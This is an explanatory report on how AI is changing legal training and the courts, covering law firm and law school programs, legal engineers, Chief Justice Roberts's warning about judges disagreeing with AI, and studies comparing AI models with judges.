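Ropes & Gray's 400-hour program is the best-known answer from a large firm. First-year associates spend the time mastering the firm's AI tools, assessing new ones and writing custom prompts for client projects, according to the Law Gazette. The firm has since extended the program to trainees and newly qualified lawyers in Europe, LawFuel reported.

Ropes & Gray also held a competition in which 25 teams of summer and first-year associates built AI tools for real legal tasks. The time counted toward their billable hours. Elizabeth Reza, a partner, said this put the work "on the same page" as everything else they did (Ropes & Gray (2026)). Counting training time this way is sensible at a firm that judges associates by their hours, since few would volunteer for work that made them look less busy.

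Latham & Watkins, another large firm, also gives its new associates formal AI training, as Karabin (2025) reported.

All the activities listed for Ropes & Gray's 400 hours concern AI, so they don't directly replace the research that juniors no longer do, but they could still teach some law. An associate who builds a tool for surveying wage laws has to decide what counts as a final wage, which exceptions matter and how to tell whether the answers are right. Writing prompts for somebody else's project would teach much less. Amy Ross, the firm's chief legal talent officer, said the work of first-year associates "will evolve" (Ropes & Gray's *How AI Is Changing Law Firm Training Strategies* (2025)).

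Morrison Foerster plans to start even earlier, by recruiting two first-year law students as "innovation associates" for summer 2027, according to its *MoFo Prepares Future Attys With New AI Summer Program* (2026). They will work with the firm's innovation team on AI tools for particular groups of lawyers, and the firm says they will also build basic legal skills. Because the program has only two places, it will be more useful to the firm as a trial of these jobs than to the job market.

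### What law schools are doing

The University of Chicago Law School has adopted one of the strictest classroom rules. In 2026–27, first-year students can't use laptops, tablets or phones in core classes such as contracts and torts, with exceptions for disabilities, designated note-takers and some class activities. They take their exams in class without internet access or electronic files. "The whole point is to do things the hard way," said William Hubbard, who chairs the school's AI committee, in a *Financial Times* column quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools Tell Students to Put AI Away* (2026).

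The University of Chicago Law School lets its students use AI for some of their work. Before class, they may use it to clarify background concepts or make up practice problems. In the first-year legal research and writing course, they write without AI but also use it for research, revision and preparing oral arguments, and they review both their writing and their use of AI with an instructor. The school explains in its strategy statement that many of them will spend the following summer in jobs where employers expect them to use AI.

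Older students who write a long research paper must now discuss it in person with their professor, who can ask about its reasoning. This is a good test of whether a student understands the paper, and partners could easily question associates about their memos in the same way.

Stanford Law School lets each professor set the rules on AI, and very few exclude it completely. The first-year writing course teaches AI in the spring. Students give the same assignment to three AI tools, then compare the answers and the risks of relying on each. The school also offers courses on building AI agents. Dean George Triantis said in the school's *Law Schools in the Age of AI* that the aim is adaptability, because the tools will keep changing.

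Chicago and Stanford both teach first-year students to use AI, though their device policies seem opposed. Chicago does so throughout the year, while Stanford's writing course waits until the spring. The schools disagree over whether to set one rule for all beginners or let professors decide.

Other schools restrict AI in graded work. Berkeley forbids students to use AI to outline, draft, revise or translate work they submit for credit, and Columbia bans it from exams and graded papers, Bloomberg Government reported. The University of Texas has nearly eliminated take-home exams, but it was also among the first to give students licenses for the legal AI products Harvey and Legora. Its dean, Bobby Chesney, told professors that the classroom is the only place where they can be certain a student is learning without AI.

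*Can law schools learn from computer science programs* (Main, 2026) argues that restrictive AI policies will leave graduates unprepared for tools they will encounter as soon as they start work. Main prefers the approach of some computer science courses, which let students use AI but grade them on whether they can explain the result.

The experiments give both sides some support. Engineers who let AI do the work learned much less, as Chicago fears, but those who asked it questions learned about as much as engineers without it. Schwarcz, whose results favored AI, still bans it for his first-year students. He thinks they must learn to spot ambiguity and test an argument before they can use AI well, though he admits he has no data to prove it. The Minnesota students were past their first year, so they already had some of those skills.

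Chicago's experience may not show whether the laptop ban works, because the rule covers every first-year section. If it covered only half of them, the school could compare the two groups' exams. Other schools could still serve as a rough comparison, since TaxProf Blog's *Chicago Law Bans Laptops in 1L Classes to Address AI* (2026) noted in July that no other law school seemed to have a similar school-wide rule.

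### Legal engineers

Some lawyers are leaving practice to build AI tools. A legal engineer turns legal work into instructions and software for an AI system. For a survey of wage laws, a legal engineer might write the criteria for a relevant statute, test the system on states where the answer is known, and work out why it got some wrong.

The job of legal engineer has no fixed definition, according to *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026). AI companies tend to use that title, while law firms prefer titles that mention innovation. Jana Elmore, the lead legal engineer at Legora, describes legal engineers as translators between the technology and the profession. She had no technical background when Legora hired her, but she had spent ten years as a litigation associate at A&O Shearman.

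In the first half of 2026, AI companies hired 46 lawyers from the 200 highest-grossing American firms, according to Firm Prospects figures reported by LawFuel. Harvey hired 22, Anthropic eight, and OpenAI and Legora five each. Forty of the 46 were associates. Fifteen became legal engineers, and the others went into research, sales, strategy and similar roles.

Those 46 lawyers account for about 0.3 percent of the nearly 16,000 moves that Firm Prospects recorded into and out of these firms. The count of 46 leaves out legal engineers whom law firms hired themselves and lawyers who came from smaller firms, so the total is certainly higher. But it would have to be many times higher to make up for the recent fall in graduate hiring at the largest firms, which hired about 540 fewer graduates in one year.

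Legal engineering is also a doubtful substitute for a first job. AI companies want lawyers from leading firms partly because those lawyers know how the work should be done, and Elmore learned that by practicing for a decade. If firms train fewer juniors, AI companies will have fewer people like her to hire.

### Being nimble in practice

To be nimble, a new lawyer needs to know how to test an unfamiliar tool, as Stanford's students do when they compare three, and not just how to learn the latest product quickly. Testing matters more because, as Chicago's strategy statement warns, today's tools may not be useful by the time current students start work. To judge the results, the lawyer must also be able to recognize a right answer.

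The experiments also suggest that an associate who asks AI why a clause is ambiguous, and then drafts the paragraph alone, will probably learn more than one who asks AI for the paragraph. This takes longer, so the partner has to allow the time. Schwarcz advises giving AI small, well-defined parts of a project and avoiding it when tired or rushed, Law360 reported. Junior associates are often tired and rushed, so a firm that wants them to follow this advice may have to change their deadlines.

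A firm can keep some of the old training and most of the savings. In the fifty-state survey, a partner could have the associate do five states by hand before seeing AI's answers. At the old pace of 24 hours for fifty states, that would take 2.4 hours and cost the client $1,200. The associate would learn how the statutes work and then immediately see where their answers differ from AI's.

Those five rows would also test the tool. If AI is right about each state 92 percent of the time and its errors are independent, there is a 34 percent chance of at least one mistake in the five. The partner could therefore honestly bill the time as checking, which a client is more likely to pay for than training.

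## What did Roberts expect AI to do to judges and their clerks?

Roberts expected AI to put judges under pressure to agree with it. At Rice University, he suggested that they would need a "great deal of courage" to disagree with AI, and he called courage an "overlooked virtue of a judge," according to The Volokh Conspiracy. So far, American judges have got into more trouble for relying on AI than for disagreeing with it. AI already saves law clerks time on routine tasks, but there is no sign yet that judges are hiring fewer clerks because of it.

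The blog quotes only those two phrases and paraphrases the rest. A weaker source, The Gentle Light's machine-written news summary *Chief Justice John Roberts says AI may make work harder*, gives Roberts's reason for expecting pressure. In that account, AI will estimate a case's likely outcome, and judges may feel they have to go along with the estimate.

Business Insider first reported his AI remarks on March 19, according to Ground News' *Chief Justice John Roberts says in the age of AI* (2026). The headline listed there includes the words "really tough for young lawyers" and is a better source for that phrase than a machine-written summary or a career coach's blog.

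Roberts used the word "courage" that day for disagreeing with software. He also used it for John Jay, the first chief justice, who declined to answer legal questions from George Washington's administration, and for the signers of the Declaration of Independence, who risked hanging.

Two of Roberts's colleagues raised different worries about AI the following month. Justice Sonia Sotomayor told law students in Alabama that AI could perpetuate "the very best in us and the very worst in us," because bad data produces bad results. A week later in Texas, Justice Clarence Thomas said of AI, "I don't even know what that is," and argued that Congress should settle some of the questions it raises, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Needs Congress to Help on AI, Clarence Thomas Says* (2026). Sotomayor's worry makes Roberts's more serious, because if AI learns from unfair past decisions,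 a judge who disagrees with it may be correcting an old mistake.

### How a prediction could put pressure on a judge

Suppose a dismissed worker sues a retailer for paying final wages late. Widely available software gives the worker an 80 percent chance of winning, and both sides know this before the judge rules. The judge hears the evidence and decides for the retailer. Judges usually explain such decisions, but this one may also feel a need to explain why the worker lost despite the software's prediction.

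The worker is then more likely to appeal. If an appeal costs $20,000 and winning it would bring in $100,000, it is worth filing when the chance of success is above 20 percent. A lawyer who would otherwise put that chance at 15 percent might put it at 30 after seeing that the software favored the client.

The figure would have no legal force of its own, because appeals courts decide questions of law for themselves. Federal judges have life tenure, so they mainly risk reversal and criticism. But judges in many states must win elections, and an opponent could campaign on how often they had ruled against the odds.

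Even a perfectly accurate forecast wouldn't show that the judge was wrong. If workers win 80 of every 100 cases that the software scores at 80 percent, then employers win the other 20, and someone has to rule for them. Now suppose that pressure leads judges to switch sides in half of those 20 cases. Workers win 90, and when the developer retrains the software on the new decisions, it gives similar workers a 90 percent chance. If the same thing keeps happening, the forecast after n rounds is

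1 − 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ

which reaches 97.5 percent after three rounds. The law and the facts of the cases would be the same as before, but the software would look more accurate and a judge would find it harder to disagree.

Federal judges already calculate the range of prison time that the federal sentencing guidelines recommend for each defendant, and they must explain any sentence outside it, which either side may appeal. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and judges now often sentence outside them. That suggests judges can get used to disagreeing with a calculated recommendation, at least when the law plainly allows it. But a public commission writes and explains the guidelines, whereas a company might keep the workings of its software secret.

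AI can also pressure judges with its arguments. In July 2025, the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued at the Supreme Court and had it answer the questions the justices had asked. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an "above-average Supreme Court advocate," according to *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026).

At his confirmation hearing in 2005, Roberts compared judges to umpires. The Nation (2024) predicted that AI would soon show one of his rulings to be clearly wrong, and that he would then sound as defensive as Ángel Hernández, a baseball umpire notorious for bad calls. A camera can show where a ball crossed the plate, so the comparison works for legal questions with a definite answer, but not for what Roberts called the law's "gray areas."

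### Does AI follow the law better than judges do?

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has tested AI on experiments that other researchers first ran with real judges. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) describes the first, in which federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant, made a difference of 45 percentage points in how often the judges upheld the decision.

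Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of the 31 judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students. Posner and Saran then changed the model's instructions to try to make it decide more like the judges, but did not succeed.

In the second experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Some judges had to use Wyoming's fairly rigid rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others used South Dakota's more flexible standard, which selects the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute. The researchers found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. In their 2021 draft,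 they noted with surprise that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap.

*Silicon Formalism*, published in February 2026, repeated this experiment with newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors under either the rule or the standard. In an April lecture, Posner called the models formalists, meaning that they apply the rules and ignore everything else. Law students tend to do the same, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

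It depends on the case. Most people would want every judge to give the same answer about which state's law governs a car accident, and the models did better on that question. The war crimes appeal is less clear. Few people would defend letting a defendant's likability decide the outcome, but the precedent was weak, so a judge could reasonably have declined to follow it. *Silicon Formalism* also defines an error as a departure from the law, even though a flexible standard deliberately leaves judges some discretion.

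The experiments also don't support a simple contrast between strict AI models and sympathetic judges. Klerman and Spamann tested about twice as many judges as the war crimes study did and found no sympathy effect. Their judges seem to have departed from the law for some other reason, perhaps because the question was technical and they had to answer it alone in under an hour. In a real court, a clerk would usually research it first. The models may also have had an advantage, because the original study was public before GPT-5 existed and could have been in its training data.

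Posner objects that the reasons an AI judge gives may not be what produced its decision. The same seems true of human judges. In the war crimes study, the judges' written reasons didn't mention the defendant's character, although it had affected their decisions most. Posner's objection that AI learns only the "official story" of the law is stronger. Published opinions leave out much of what influences judges, so a model that learns from them will imitate how judges justify decisions better than how they make them.

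A study of sentencing appears to favor AI more clearly, though its measure of accuracy favors anyone who avoids extremes. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average, which the study treats as a minimal standard of accuracy. If three judges give sentences of 4, 6 and 11 years, the average is 7, and the judges are off by about 2.7 years on average. A model that always gives 5 years is off by only 2, even if 5 years isn't the right sentence.

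### When AI disagrees with itself

AI systems give different answers about the meaning of ordinary words, which decides many disputes over statutes and contracts. That puts less pressure on judges than if every system gave the same answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that models' interpretations were unstable and often differed from people's. Changing the format of a question could change the answer completely.

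Carissa Chen asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts, using more than 800,000 queries. She found that their answers changed over time and depended heavily on their training data, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*. She argued that a person who is asked whether a tomato is a vegetable will probably give the same answer in six months, but a commercial model may not.

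These results are compatible with the perfect scores in *Silicon Formalism*. Applying a rule about car accidents to the facts gives an answer, but often no such rule settles what a word ordinarily means. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Even if later models are more consistent, lawyers on each side will look for a system and a wording of the question that favor their client. If the resulting AI answers conflict, a judge won't need special courage to reject one.

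### Do judges defer to automated advice?

Kentucky has tried something close to what Roberts described. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. If the score was low or moderate, judges had to release the defendant without money bail or give a reason for doing otherwise. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law changed how judges set bail, but that they gradually returned to their old habits. They evidently found it easy to disagree with the score.

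A full analysis drafted by a language model may be harder to resist than a score, because a reader can accept a mistake in it without noticing. Some law students did this in the Los Angeles trial with default judgments.

In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, issued orders with serious errors, including false quotations and false descriptions of what the plaintiffs had alleged. They blamed an intern and a clerk who had used AI. Lawyers in the cases spotted the mistakes, and the Senate Judiciary Committee criticized both judges, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). Neals then banned generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers.

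Both judges signed text that nobody had checked properly. They weren't giving in to pressure from a prediction, so they needed better checking more than courage. Roberts's warning applies to a judge who knows that an AI's answer differs from their own, but a judge who reads an AI draft first may never form their own view. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, argue that the way software presents its answers strongly affects how judges use them. As a simple precaution, judges could write down their own view before they read the AI's answer.

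### How much do judges use AI?

The best evidence is a late 2025 survey reported in Jaitley and Linna's *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). They sampled 502 federal judges at random, and 112 replied. Just over 60 percent of those who replied had used AI in their judicial work. But only 17 percent used it weekly and 5 percent daily, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. The survey didn't include Supreme Court justices.

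With 112 replies, the 60 percent figure has a margin of error of about nine points. It could also be misleading if judges interested in AI were more likely to respond, since 390 judges didn't answer. Althouse (2026), in *My law clerks would be wasting 30, 45 minutes, an hour*, suspects the true share is higher, because 60 percent is only the share who admitted to it.

Federal judges have no common policy on AI. A third of those surveyed allow it in their chambers, 20 percent prohibit it, 17.6 percent discourage it and 24.1 percent have no official policy, according to ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*. More than 45 percent said their court had offered no AI training.

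For now, judges may find it harder to admit to using AI than to disagree with it, because being open about using it can attract criticism. In February 2026, a federal appeals court noted that the trial judge in a Texas voting case had told the *Wall Street Journal* how AI helped him with an election case, though it wasn't certain that this was the same case. The court repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026)).

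China has moved faster. Some of its courts use software that finds similar past cases and drafts judgments, according to Ferrari (2026). A judge there who wants to depart from the usual result may already have a machine-written draft that reaches that result.

### Stalled federal rules

The federal judiciary set up a task force in 2025 to consider whether courts need new policies on AI, according to Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*. That August it also asked for comments on a draft rule of evidence, Rule 707, which would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses. If a party in Roberts's scenario offered an AI forecast as evidence, such a rule could let the judge exclude it as unreliable, but the rule wouldn't stop the judge from reading the same forecast in private.

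By November 2026, judiciary officials were "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Critics worried about the burden on lawyers, and officials struggled to define AI. They also struggled to keep up with the technology, because a federal rule usually takes years to pass and AI models change every few months.

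A permanent committee can revise its advice faster than that. On November 24, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced one with 18 members, including judges, practicing lawyers and people from legal technology companies. It will recommend safeguards, ethical standards and training for the state's courts.

Ho and Martin propose that the judiciary run its own secure system where judges can try the strongest models. Researchers could also use it to test Roberts's prediction by giving judges the same practice cases, showing half the judges an AI forecast, and counting how many changed their decisions.

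### Law clerks

Law clerks do the part of a judge's work that AI handles best. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge in the voting case, said his clerks would spend 30 minutes to an hour compiling a chronology, which AI now does instantly. He called the tool "just an extra set of eyes" in remarks to the *Washington Post* that Althouse quoted.

That saves a useful but small amount of time. If AI saved a clerk 45 minutes on each of 150 cases, it would free about 112 hours, or roughly 6 percent of a 2,000-hour year. Bench memos, which summarize a case and the relevant law for a judge before a hearing, take much longer to write. According to WashU Law, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have shown state trial judges in Pennsylvania prototypes of tools that write these memos. If those tools work well, AI will change a clerk's job far more than it has so far.

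Faster work is less likely to eliminate clerks' jobs than associates' jobs, because judges don't bill anyone for their clerks' hours. A Supreme Court justice can hire four clerks and a federal trial judge usually has two or three, even in a quiet year. Most courts also have a backlog, so judges can use the time saved to decide cases sooner. The main risk to clerks' jobs is that Congress or a state legislature will see the time saved as a reason to cut courts' budgets.

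For the smaller class of 2025, clerkships fell only slightly faster than jobs overall. Judges often choose clerks a year or more ahead, so they made many of these decisions before AI could write a reliable bench memo.

AI could change what clerks learn before it changes how many of them judges hire. A clerk who drafts a memo and then discusses it with a judge gets close feedback that many associates don't. If AI writes the first draft, the clerk may become mainly a checker, and the errors in New Jersey and Mississippi show how badly checking can fail. Judges prohibit AI in one in five chambers, where clerks still do their own research and writing. Law firms that no longer teach those skills may find such clerks especially valuable.
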